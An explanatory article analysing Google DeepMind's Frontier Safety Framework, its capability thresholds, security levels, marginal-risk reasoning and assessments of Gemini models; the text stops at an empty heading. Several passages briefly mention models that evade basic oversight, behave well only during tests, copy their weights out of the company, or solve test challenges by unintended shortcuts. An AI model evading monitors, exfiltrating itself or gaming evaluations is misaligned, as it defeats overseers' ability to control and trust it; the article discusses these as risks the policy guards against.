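# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: how it weighs benefits against critical capability levels

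## What is the Frontier Safety Framework, and what is a critical capability level?

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's published set of rules for handling severe risks from its most capable AI models, chiefly the Gemini family. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, issued the first version in May 2024. The rules are based on capability thresholds that Google calls critical capability levels (CCLs). Without safeguards, a model that reaches one could raise the risk of severe harm, for instance by helping an amateur develop a biological weapon. Google describes how it tests whether a model is approaching a threshold and how it then chooses safeguards. The company's general safety practices cover other risks.

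Most large AI developers now have a document of this kind. Google was the third frontier company to adopt one, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

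### Four versions in two years

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework on its website: 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Version 3.1 appears to be the latest. Rijo (2026) identified it as the newest in a trade-press article of 23 September, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still uses its terms.

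Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* was a pilot, which the company aimed to implement by early 2025. Eight people developed it, Lewis Ho and Rohin Shah first among them, under a leadership group that included DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. They set seven critical capability levels (CCLs) in four domains: biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine learning research and development (ML R&D), and autonomy (the misuse of models that can act on their own over long periods).

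Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) expanded the biosecurity domain to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It dropped autonomy as a separate domain, since most of the advanced risk from autonomy now fell under a new section on models that deliberately undermine human control. It also recommended a level of protection against model theft for each misuse CCL, a change that Google DeepMind (2025) placed near the top of its announcement. Several outside groups, including METR and the UK AI Safety Institute, gave input.

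Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers and rewrote most of the thresholds. The current version, 3.1 (2026), added a second, lower class of thresholds, merged the misalignment section with the one on AI research, and raised the recommended protection for three of the five CCLs. Neither version lists its authors. Three Google staff, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), announced 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and the company added a short passage to the same post for 3.1.

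The framework's rules cover frontier models, which Google defines as general-purpose models whose abilities to reason and act come close to or exceed those of its other models. Google's best model would therefore count even if it trailed competitors' models.

### From a path to harm to a threshold

To set a CCL, Google first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then determines the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to play a role in one of them, and that set is the CCL.

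Biosecurity is a useful example because Google explained its reasoning in version 1.0. Non-experts can't use many dangerous biological agents because they don't know how harmful the agents are or how to acquire and misuse them. A language model that supplied this knowledge would remove that obstacle. Google therefore set the threshold at the point where a model could significantly enable a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. A separate CCL covered helping experts invent new pathogens.

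A CCL describes what a model could do without its safeguards, so a heavily protected model can be well past one without being dangerous in use. In version 2.0, Google also cautioned that it had chosen the CCLs conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. Version 3.0 dropped that caution and added harm to the definitions. The CBRN threshold had covered significant assistance with scientific protocols that would substantially increase a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Since 3.0, it has covered help that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The new definition is arguably closer to what matters, but it is harder to test. Evaluators can measure in a laboratory how much a model helps a novice with a task, but to calculate expected harm they must also estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed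 and how bad the result would be.

For the misuse thresholds, Google measures what is "additional" against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach a threshold even if last year's chatbots were already as helpful.

The lower thresholds in version 3.1, called tracked capability levels (TCLs), mark the points at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm.

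| Threshold | What the model does or can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 (CCL) | Helps enough with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (CCL, exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
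| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (CCL) | Has sped up AI development substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 (CCL) | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | 4 |
| CBRN uplift TCL | Helps the same actors enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None stated |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Understands its own situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None stated |

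Google's glossary has no definition of "significant" or "severe", so the line between the two classes rests on the company's judgement.

The wording of the second TCL comes almost unchanged from Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which was a CCL in versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 3.0, Google labelled that level illustrative and tied no decision to it. A TCL ranks below a CCL, but a model that reaches this one now undergoes periodic assessments of the risk it poses, including from use inside the company. Version 3.1 has no successor to the old Level 2, which covered models that could undermine control even while someone monitored their written reasoning.

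The security levels in the last column concern a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use any dangerous capabilities it has. Google takes its levels from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers. It adopts RAND's goals for each level but does not commit to the specific measures RAND lists. Google added level 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with defences against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and round-the-clock incident response. Google recommends these levels to the whole industry, for reasons that involve both the harm to innovation and what other companies do.

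### The five steps

Version 3.1 has a five-step process for managing risk, which Google runs at various points in a model's life, before and after release.

The first step is risk identification, in which staff look for ways models could cause significant or severe harm and work out specific scenarios. They have identified four domains so far: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and AI research with misalignment. Google continues to look for others.

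Google next assesses inherent risk, meaning the risk before safeguards. It conducts a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, but may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the risk. The assessment centers on early warning evaluations, which are tests of dangerous capabilities, built around the scenarios, that show how close a model is to a threshold. Testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing time that a determined user would, because without them it may look less capable than it is. Later versions built on the same foundational training run get a lighter check first. Google repeats the full assessment only if their capabilities have grown materially and the growth could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

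Because models improve between assessments, Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat before each CCL, to signal that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment. Version 1.0 specified the size of this buffer. Google aimed to test for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and to design the tests so that a model would trigger an alert before it came within that distance of a CCL. (Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and algorithmic improvements in one measure. A sixfold increase meant, very roughly, a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.) Version 3.1 specifies no such interval. Releases and jumps in capability prompt assessments instead, and the alert threshold may be based on expert opinion as well as test scores.

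The third step is mitigation. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, either security mitigations that protect the weights or deployment mitigations such as refusal training, monitoring and account checks. Google can also move the alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model is far from the CCL. It may choose some safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold.

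Fourth, Google assesses the residual risk, which is what remains with the safeguards in place. It runs penetration tests on its security systems and uses red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards as an adversary would. A model that has reached a CCL also needs a safety case, which is a written, reviewable argument that the risks tied to that CCL have been reduced to an acceptable level. A TCL requires the assessment but not a safety case. For the thresholds on AI research and misalignment, this work also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as letting a model build internal security infrastructure, because these harms can occur without a public release.

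The process ends with a risk acceptance determination, in which Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further development or deployment.

### A threshold that lost its number

The framework depends on being able to tell when a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), but the definitions of these levels have changed. The clearest example is the threshold for speeding up AI research.

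In version 1.0, Google set the critical capability level for accelerating AI research at a model that "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab" if the lab deployed it widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 changed this to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, substantially accelerating AI progress from 2020 to 2024 rates. The example became a doubling. Version 3.0 kept the substantial acceleration but measured it against "historical rates" and gave no number. Version 3.1 uses the same wording as 3.0.

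The change from 3X to 2x is not necessarily a tightening, because the numbers measure different things. The 3X refers to algorithmic progress alone, while the 2x refers to AI progress as a whole, which also comes from more computing power. If algorithms account for half of all progress, tripling that half gives 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2, so the two examples set the same bar. If algorithms account for only a quarter, tripling that quarter gives 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5, so the older example set a lower bar. Google published no conversion between the two numbers, and both were examples rather than limits.

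Even so, a numerical example gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. If a Google model had raised AI progress to two and a half times its 2020–2024 rate, Google could hardly have claimed under version 2.0 that the threshold had not been reached. Under version 3.1 it could, by arguing that the acceleration was not yet substantial. The dates also fixed the baseline, whereas "historical rates" may come to include years in which AI was already speeding up the research. Suppose progress has risen to 1.5 times the 2020–2024 rate, and a new model lifts it to 2.1 times. That is more than double the old baseline but only 40 per cent above the rate of the most recent years.

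The change of verb may matter as much as the missing number. Under the "could" wording, a model can be assessed before anyone has used it, whereas "has been used" requires the acceleration to have already happened, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold.

Flynn and colleagues gave no specific reason for dropping the number, writing only that they had "sharpened" the CCL definitions in general to single out the threats that call for the strictest governance. There are several respectable reasons to drop it. No agreed measure of AI progress exists, and a figure like 2x suggests a precision that nobody has. Google also expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from any one model, which makes it hard to determine how much a given model contributes. The company may now use information about its own research progress as evidence, because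 it considers outside groups unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. Such evidence is richer than a test score and hard to reduce to one ratio. A less flattering reason is that a developer without a number has more room to decide when stronger and costlier security is due. Google's publications don't establish which of these reasons mattered most.

The cyber threshold was loosened in the same way. In version 2.0 it referred to cutting the cost of serious attacks by "an order of magnitude or more", and in 3.0 to "sufficient uplift". But the threshold for full automation of AI research became stricter, because a model can now reach it while still expensive to run. Version 1.0 required the model to do the work at a fraction of human labour costs, but since 3.0 roughly comparable costs have been enough.

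Whether a model has reached the acceleration threshold now depends on what counts as "significant", and the framework gives no figure for this. In October 2026, Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon.

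## How do benefits and the conduct of other companies enter the framework?

Google defines its capability thresholds by the harm a model could do, regardless of its benefits. It considers benefits later, when deciding how much protection a model needs. They appear in a rule on publishing model weights, in the reasons for the recommended security levels, and in a general note on proportionality. None of the framework's four versions contains a formula for weighing benefits or a tally of what a model might contribute to medicine, education or any other field.

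Google's announcement of the framework gave benefits a larger role than the rules did. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) says that a mitigation plan should take into account the "overall balance of benefits and risks". Under the rules that Google published the same day, a response plan takes into account the threshold, the test results, any additional risks and the deployment context, but not benefits. Google called a balance between mitigating risks and "fostering access and innovation" crucial, but only in a list of future work. It also noted that a dangerous capability may be closely tied to a useful one. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help both engineers who repair them and criminals who exploit them, so a safeguard against the criminals may also hinder the engineers.

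### Publishing the weights

The framework explicitly compares benefits with risks only for open release, which means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Since version 2.0, Google has allowed itself to depart from a recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The security levels exist to prevent theft of the weights, so without an exception they would in effect ban open release for any model past a threshold.

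In version 2.0, the comparison was one of two examples of why Google might adjust a recommended level. In version 3.0, Google also wrote the comparison into the rules for accepting risk, and version 3.1 extended it to models at the new, lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Google has not said which benefits count or how it would measure them.

The exception is also narrower than it looks, because a favourable comparison settles only the question of security. Publishing the weights is a release outside the company, so a model past a misuse threshold would still have to pass a separate test of its deployment safeguards, and benefits do not count in that test. An open model would find it hard to pass, because users can strip out refusal training and Google cannot monitor copies on other people's machines. On a strict reading, such a model could pass mainly because equally capable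 models were already available, or because few people had tried to misuse them. Google may not read its own rules so strictly, and it has not explained how the two tests fit together.

### What stronger security costs

Google repeatedly cites "costs to innovation" in its reasons for its security levels. It doesn't define the phrase, but the measures it listed in version 1.0 suggest what it means. At one level, staff outside the core research team could no longer open the raw model on their own authority. At a higher level, everyone with access would have to work on hardened, tamper-resistant machines. At the highest level, people would generally have no access to the weights, and the most valuable models would run on dedicated hardware. Rules like these slow experiments down, so they first affect the developer's own research rather than the benefit the public gets from a finished model.

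For the cyber threshold, this drawback counts against stronger protection. In version 3.1, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that can greatly assist cyber attacks, but it still recommends only level 2+, which is not aimed at state attackers. It reasons that defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt after a theft, so higher levels are "likely not warranted". Google makes a similar argument about harmful manipulation, where it expects harm to build up more slowly and social defences to be workable.

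For full automation of AI research, by contrast, Google recommends level 4 even though it may have "substantial innovation costs". Thieves with enough computing power could use a model that can do this to reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time, and there might be no effective way to defend against the result. In version 3.0, Google added an argument against going above level 3 for the threshold on speeding up AI research: the weights alone are worth less to a thief if the acceleration comes from whole systems of models.

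CBRN threats are the only risk for which Google's reasons leave out innovation. Google argues that a leaked model could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but that the actors who would gain most from it have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it.

The cyber and automation cases differ in whether anyone could defend against the stolen model. That is a sensible question, but Google's answer for cyber is uncertain. Google offers no evidence for it in the framework, and the outcome depends partly on how quickly ordinary organisations repair their systems.

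Concern about harm to innovation evidently pushes Google towards lighter security, but Google's reasons don't determine a specific level. When Google raised the three misuse thresholds from level 2 to level 2+ in April 2026, it left the explanations almost word for word the same. For cyber, it had used the argument that the drawbacks of higher security probably outweighed the benefits to support level 2, and seven months later it used the same argument to support level 2+. The CBRN explanation now fits rather badly, because Google still argues that the likely beneficiaries are weak thieves but recommends extra defences against strong ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, gives a better reason for the change than Google did, pointing to a growing recognition that insiders are a serious risk for AI companies.

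### A note on proportionality

In a note at the end of the rules for accepting risk in versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis and calls proportionality central to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced a risk enough. It says safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of the model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

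The "thus" suggests that the balance follows from matching safeguards to risk. Small risks get light safeguards, so they don't hold up useful work for little gain in safety. On this reading, a model's usefulness never justifies accepting more risk. Flynn and colleagues similarly wrote that the framework was designed to address risks "in proportion to their severity". But the note appears among the rules for accepting risk. If innovation is something to balance at that point, a reviewer could fairly conclude that a very useful model may carry somewhat more risk than a trivial one, since the note doesn't rule this out.

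Google can sometimes avoid weighing benefits against harms by choosing who gets a model. On 30 September 2026, it withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were trusted cyber defenders, who received the model without guardrails through Google's Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google treats the scope of a release as one factor in its risk, so a small release to defenders can deliver much of the benefit without anyone having to decide how many additional attacks that benefit would justify.

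### From a condition to a comparison

Version 1.0 does not make its commitments conditional on what other companies do. Three days after publishing it, ahead of an international summit in Seoul, Google DeepMind (2024) called for "a common, global approach to frontier AI safety", but this was advice to governments and did not limit the company's own commitments.

Version 2.0 described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively. It also limited Google's own commitment by saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Taken literally, this condition covered everything in the document, including the tests for dangerous capabilities, so Google could have stopped testing without breaking its own rules if its rivals had not adopted similar protocols.

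Whether rivals have followed Google depends on what counts as similar, since a company can publish a safety policy and still protect its models less well than Google does. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish such policies and four more joined later, but only twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of the twelve is Chinese.

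Google removed the "may depend" clause in version 3.0 and has not restored it. It kept the belief behind the clause, that its security recommendations will be effective only if the entire frontier field applies them and will otherwise be "of limited social utility". It goes further for level 4, emphasising that the whole field must adopt that level of security.

The removal makes Google's commitment firmer in one respect, because Google no longer reserves a general right to abandon it. But in the same version, Google added comparisons with other companies' models to its rules for accepting risk. Rivals' conduct, which had been a reservation in the introduction, could now affect the decision on a particular model.

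### Marginal risk

These comparisons concern marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that from models already available. When Google assesses the deployment safeguards for a model that has passed a misuse threshold, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable but has weaker safeguards. Google reasons that its own release is then less likely to increase risk materially. Other factors include the strength of Google's safeguards, the scope of the release and the record of past misuse.

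Another company's model matters only at this stage, when the comparison is with the world as it is. The misuse thresholds are still defined relative to a world without generative AI.

The framework also lets Google take other companies' security into account. Google may count its protection as adequate, even below the recommended level, if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. It may also adjust the recommended level if equally capable public models have weaker security. The corresponding exception in version 2.0 instead required that comparable models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under the present wording, a rival's model with weaker security could count in favour of lighter security at Google even if it had contributed to severe harm.

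The deployment test for models that can speed up or automate AI research does not mention rivals' models. Google explains this only in general terms, saying that harm arises from different deployments in the two cases. The omission makes sense, because a model that undermines control of Google's own systems causes harm regardless of what other companies have released.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison can change. Google publishes no figures of this kind. Suppose criminals carry out four severe cyber attacks a year without help from advanced AI. A new Google model reaches the cyber threshold and would add ten more without safeguards. Its safeguards stop 90 per cent of those, so it adds one.

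If no other model on the market is as capable, that one attack is the model's marginal risk. Suppose instead that a rival already sells an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 40 per cent of attacks, so that it adds six a year. If nine in ten of the criminals who could get past Google's safeguards could have used the rival's model anyway, Google's release adds only a tenth of an attack a year.

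| Severe attacks a year (hypothetical) | No equal on the market | Rival with weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Before Google's release | 4 | 10 |
| After Google's release | 5 | 10.1 |
| Marginal risk of the release | 1 | 0.1 |

Google's model and safeguards are the same in both columns. If the company's limit were half an attack a year, it would have to hold the model back when the world was relatively safe but could release it when the world was twice as dangerous. Security follows the same pattern. If no comparable model is on the market, a thief can get the capability only from Google, so the case for level 2+ security is strong. If a rival has a comparable model whose weights are easier to steal, Google could decide that a lower level is adequate.

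### If every company reasoned this way

There is a good case for considering marginal risk. In the second column, holding the model back would prevent one attack in ten years, but hospitals, programmers and security teams would have to do without it. Some customers might turn to the rival, whose safeguards are worse. A rule that ignored these effects would do real harm for very little protection.

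This rule can understate the total risk when the rival applies it too. Suppose both companies sell equally capable models whose safeguards stop 40 per cent of attacks, and the same criminals could use either. Withdrawing one model would prevent almost no attacks, so each company can truthfully say that its own marginal risk is near zero. Yet the two models together add six attacks a year. Risk can also accumulate over successive releases. If each new model may add at most half an attack, ten companies releasing one after another can add five in total while each stays within the limit.

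Google's wording limits the decline somewhat. In its deployment example, the rival's safeguards are less effective than Google's, and its security test requires protection that at least matches what others apply. A company that followed these examples would not become the least careful in the field, but its standards could fall towards those of the company that was, which may follow no rules at all. Google also doesn't specify whether its security has to match the best of its peers, the average or the weakest.

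The comparison also depends on facts that can change. The rival may fix its safeguards or withdraw its model a month later, and then the Google model becomes the easier route for criminals. Google may update its risk assessments after release, for example after an incident, but it doesn't commit to a new assessment when a competitor improves. The standard of comparison also moves as models get better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google belongs to, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that the security landscape evolves continuously, which makes it hard to set clear thresholds for cyber attacks.

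A company could keep the sensible part of the argument by using marginal risk only to compare releases, while maintaining a fixed minimum of safeguards whatever its rivals did. Google's published rules include no such minimum.

### Which safeguards work alone

The case for collective adoption is strongest for the security of model weights. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls this "a collective-action problem", because one developer's security is worth much less to society if others don't match it. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies hold equally capable models, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If one company cuts its own chance to 2 per cent, the total falls only to about 60 per cent. If all five do so, it falls to about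 10 per cent. One company's effort would help even less if thieves picked the easiest target.

The calculation assumes five equal models, however. When one company is ahead, only its weights have the new capability, so cutting its chance of theft from 20 per cent to 2 per cent cuts society's risk by the same amount until someone catches up. This matters most for full automation of AI research, where Google insists most firmly on collective action. Google reasonably worries that strict security could slow a careful leader until a careless rival overtook it. That is a stronger reason to get other companies to agree in advance than to delay security until they do.

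Security also protects a company's own systems. In version 3.1, Google added unauthorised modification of weights to the dangers its security should prevent, and it wants the same measures to stop a model from copying itself out. Preventing either protects the company's users, whatever its competitors do. Monitoring models that work inside the company is similarly useful regardless of what competitors do, and so is testing for dangerous capabilities, which can also warn governments and competitors.

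Refusal training and account checks fall somewhere in between. A determined attacker can go to another provider, but not everyone who tries to misuse a chatbot will do so. A company that catches an attacker can also warn the others. Google can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members are Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, its members have set up a mechanism for sharing information about threats from frontier AI.

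Google has sometimes acted without waiting for other companies. It raised its recommended security for the misuse thresholds to level 2+ without requiring that others do the same, and it unilaterally held Gemini 4 Argon back from the public.

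## When does Google count safeguards as sufficient, and must it stop if they are not?

Google's own staff decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and they take comparisons with other companies' models into account. If they find the risk unacceptable, Google may not release the model outside the company. Google no longer says it would pause development then, and none of the framework's versions gives a figure for acceptable risk.

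### The acceptance tests

In version 3.1, Google's test depends on which threshold a model has reached. A model below all of them passes automatically, because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. Google may still add safeguards to such a model, but the model doesn't need them to pass, so the decision is reliable only if the capability tests are.

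A model past a threshold has to meet one condition on deployment mitigations and another on the security of its weights.

| Threshold reached | Condition on deployment mitigations | Where that condition applies | Condition on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nowhere | None |
| Misuse (CBRN, cyber or manipulation) | Residual risk of harm is at an acceptable level | Release outside Google | Recommended level, or another that Google judges adequate |
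| AI research (acceleration or automation) | Residual risk of severe harm is at an acceptable level | Release outside Google and high-risk internal use | Recommended level, or another that Google judges adequate |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Residual risk of significant harm is at an acceptable level, or the model very probably lacks the harmful tendencies | Release outside Google and high-risk internal use | A level that Google judges adequate |

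The deployment condition for misuse does not cover Google's own use or further development of a model. Google's staff could therefore work with a model that is past the CBRN threshold and has no refusal training, as long as its weights are secure enough. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with the risk of misuse by insiders. The exemption is also practical, since engineers need access to the raw model to test it and build its safeguards. In version 1.0, however, the second-highest level of deployment protection included some control over internal access, such as automated monitoring of large-scale use.

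The AI research thresholds restrict internal use only if it is "high-risk", meaning it could enable a severe threat scenario. Version 3.0 referred to "large scale" internal use instead. The new wording covers a small team that lets a model build security infrastructure, but not thousands of employees who use the same model for routine work. Google counts automating AI research as high-risk, so using a model for this needs approval, but training that model further does not.

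A model that can evade basic oversight may still pass the test for the stealth threshold if Google considers it very unlikely to have a tendency to cause the relevant kind of harm. This is harder to establish than a lack of ability, because a model that is good at stealth may also be good at behaving well during tests. Google offers this alternative only at this lower threshold. At the AI research CCLs, a model's tendencies are one consideration among several.

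### What "acceptable" means

Google does not say how much weight its reviewers should give each factor they may consider, such as the scope of a release or what would happen if someone got around the safeguards.

Version 1.0 came closer to a measurable standard. For its second-highest level of deployment protection, Google described safeguards that would keep incidents below a number set in advance. A red team would have to show that the safeguards met this target before the model's release. Setting the target first matters because a company that sees the results first can decide that whatever it achieved is enough. But Google called its protection levels illustrative and never assigned them to particular CCLs. In version 2.0, Google based a new review process for every misuse CCL on the second-highest level, but left out the target.

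Google made the standard somewhat stricter between the two latest versions, 3.0 and 3.1. In version 3.0, Google gave the example of tests showing that safeguards had made the risk "substantially lower" than it would be without them. Safeguards that removed most of an enormous risk could meet that description and still leave a large one. The example in version 3.1 is of tests suggesting that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards. Google also removed the words "for example" from the acceptance rules. Version 3.0 had deemed a model acceptable "if, for example," it met the conditions, which left room for other grounds.

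The glossary of version 3.1 describes acceptable levels of residual risk as "determined by the T/CCLs as relevant", where T/CCLs covers both classes of threshold. Since a model below every threshold is acceptable without special safeguards, one natural reading is that a model above a threshold should, with safeguards, be no more dangerous than one just below it.

Under this reading, if a model without safeguards would add *k* times as much expected harm as a model exactly at the threshold, its safeguards must prevent at least 1 − 1/*k* of that harm. A model twice as dangerous as one at the threshold needs safeguards that prevent half the harm, one ten times as dangerous needs 90 per cent, and one a hundred times as dangerous needs 99 per cent. Safeguards that were sufficient for one generation of models could therefore be inadequate for the next, even if nobody had found a new way around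 them.

Google has not adopted this formula and would struggle to fill in the numbers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes estimates of harm from CBRN scenarios as "highly uncertain" because historical data is so scarce. For AI research, Google does not attempt such estimates. This is a fair reason not to publish a limit in expected deaths or dollars, but Google could still set a more modest standard, such as how long a safeguard must withstand skilled testers before Google relies on it.

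### Security below the recommended level

The recommended security levels are defaults, and Google may judge a lower level adequate on grounds such as other companies' security and the benefits of open release. In version 3.1, Google added "mitigations already in place" to these grounds without explaining what the mitigations would have to achieve. Google could therefore use this ground after carefully establishing that existing defences do the same job as the missing ones, or after little more than deciding to leave things as they are.

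The security condition is still the only one that applies to further development. Read literally, it means Google could not accept the risk of developing a model past a CCL if it judged the protection of the weights inadequate. This is the closest the current rules come to limiting development, but Google decides what counts as adequate, even though it is the company that wants to continue.

### From a hold to a check before release

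Google was more explicit about stopping in 2024. In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a model reached the early warning threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. A pause was only one option, but either response had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that no model at a CCL was deployed without appropriate mitigations. The security requirement limited development because a model acquires its capabilities during training, so Google would have needed the security in place before training brought a model to a CCL.

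In version 2.0, Google wrote that the response plan "may involve" pausing deployment or development until it could apply adequate mitigations. Google had previously written "would" instead of "may", and the new passage no longer stated an outcome that the plan had to ensure.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no sentence about a hold, but they require a stronger check before release. Under version 2.0, Google's governance body had to approve the safety case only before "general availability", meaning a public release for production use without significant restrictions, so a limited preview could go ahead without approval. Since version 3.0, the requirement has covered every external deployment of a model past a misuse CCL and some internal uses of models past the AI research CCLs.

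So the framework became stronger on release, because a model that needs approval can't be released for as long as the reviewers refuse. But it became weaker on development, because Google dropped any explicit statement that it might stop training a more capable model while it worked on the safeguards.

Version 3.1 also dropped a word from Google's statement of confidence in its process. In version 3.0, Google said it believed the process would let it "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk, and in version 3.1 it removed "reliably". Google gave no reason, but it may have wanted to avoid overstating what testing can achieve. The sentence doesn't state a duty, so the edit probably matters less than the loss of the hold.

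All the approvals are internal. Version 3.1 leaves them to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. It also mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities. That passage doesn't commit the company to stopping work on the model or give the authorities a veto.

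### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

In August 2025, when version 2.0 was in force, Google first faced serious doubt about whether a model had reached a CCL. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model, which explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, reached the alert thresholds for both CBRN and cyber. Google concluded that it had not reached the cyber CCL, but could not rule out that it had reached the CBRN CCL.

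The CBRN finding came mainly from an exercise with eight internal and seven external experts. They worked through what an attacker with few resources would need at each stage, then estimated how much the model would improve the attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They judged that the model helped substantially more than web searches at some stages. But its answers did not consistently get a user past all the main obstacles, and external testers found errors that only an expert would notice.

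Google released the model before it had settled the question. It added safeguards against dangerous answers, automated and human review of usage, and penalties for abusive accounts. In its safety case, Google argued partly that building such a weapon would take many interactions with the model, each giving Google another chance to detect the attempt. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. Security was already in line with RAND's level 2, which the model card called "required" for this CCL, although the framework only recommended it.

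Google handled this uncertainty cautiously by treating a CCL that a model might have reached much like one it had reached. It later made this a stated rule. If the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, Google labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. But outsiders could not check the safety case, because it was internal and Google withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse.

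### Gemini 3 Pro

Three months later, Google reported that further analysis showed Deep Think was below the CBRN CCL. It also found that its new model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached any CCL and did not even meet the alert threshold for CBRN.

The second finding is a little surprising because Gemini 3 Pro fell below an alert threshold that its predecessor had reached, despite similar or better scores. Its score on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories showed no statistically significant change. It improved significantly on a set of biology research tasks, with a notable gain over Deep Think in questions on cloning. Between the two models, Google had adopted version 3.0 of the framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

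There are reasons to take the new finding seriously. Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of what an amateur could do in a laboratory. Google's experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and rarely gave enough detail to act on, and external testers found that it sometimes made less-trained users worse off. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with or without language models, including an earlier Gemini model. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution. Still, the case shows that changing a definition can change which models trigger a response, even when their capabilities stay the same.

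In cyber, Gemini 3 Pro did meet the alert threshold. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, each built around a single skill such as developing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. The scoring was deliberately generous. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have a 78 per cent chance of passing a challenge (1 − 0.98⁷⁵). Google also counted two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro had solved through an unintended shortcut, because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

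Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the CCL because it solved none of a harder set of 13 challenges from start to finish. These challenges simulated complete attacks with several stages. Because the model had reached no CCL, it passed the acceptance test without needing a safety case, although Google still added cyber safeguards. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), as quoted by the policy-analysis site ConductAtlas, reported greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro's but placed the new model, like Gemini 3 Pro, between the alert threshold and the CCL.

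### Gemini 4 Argon

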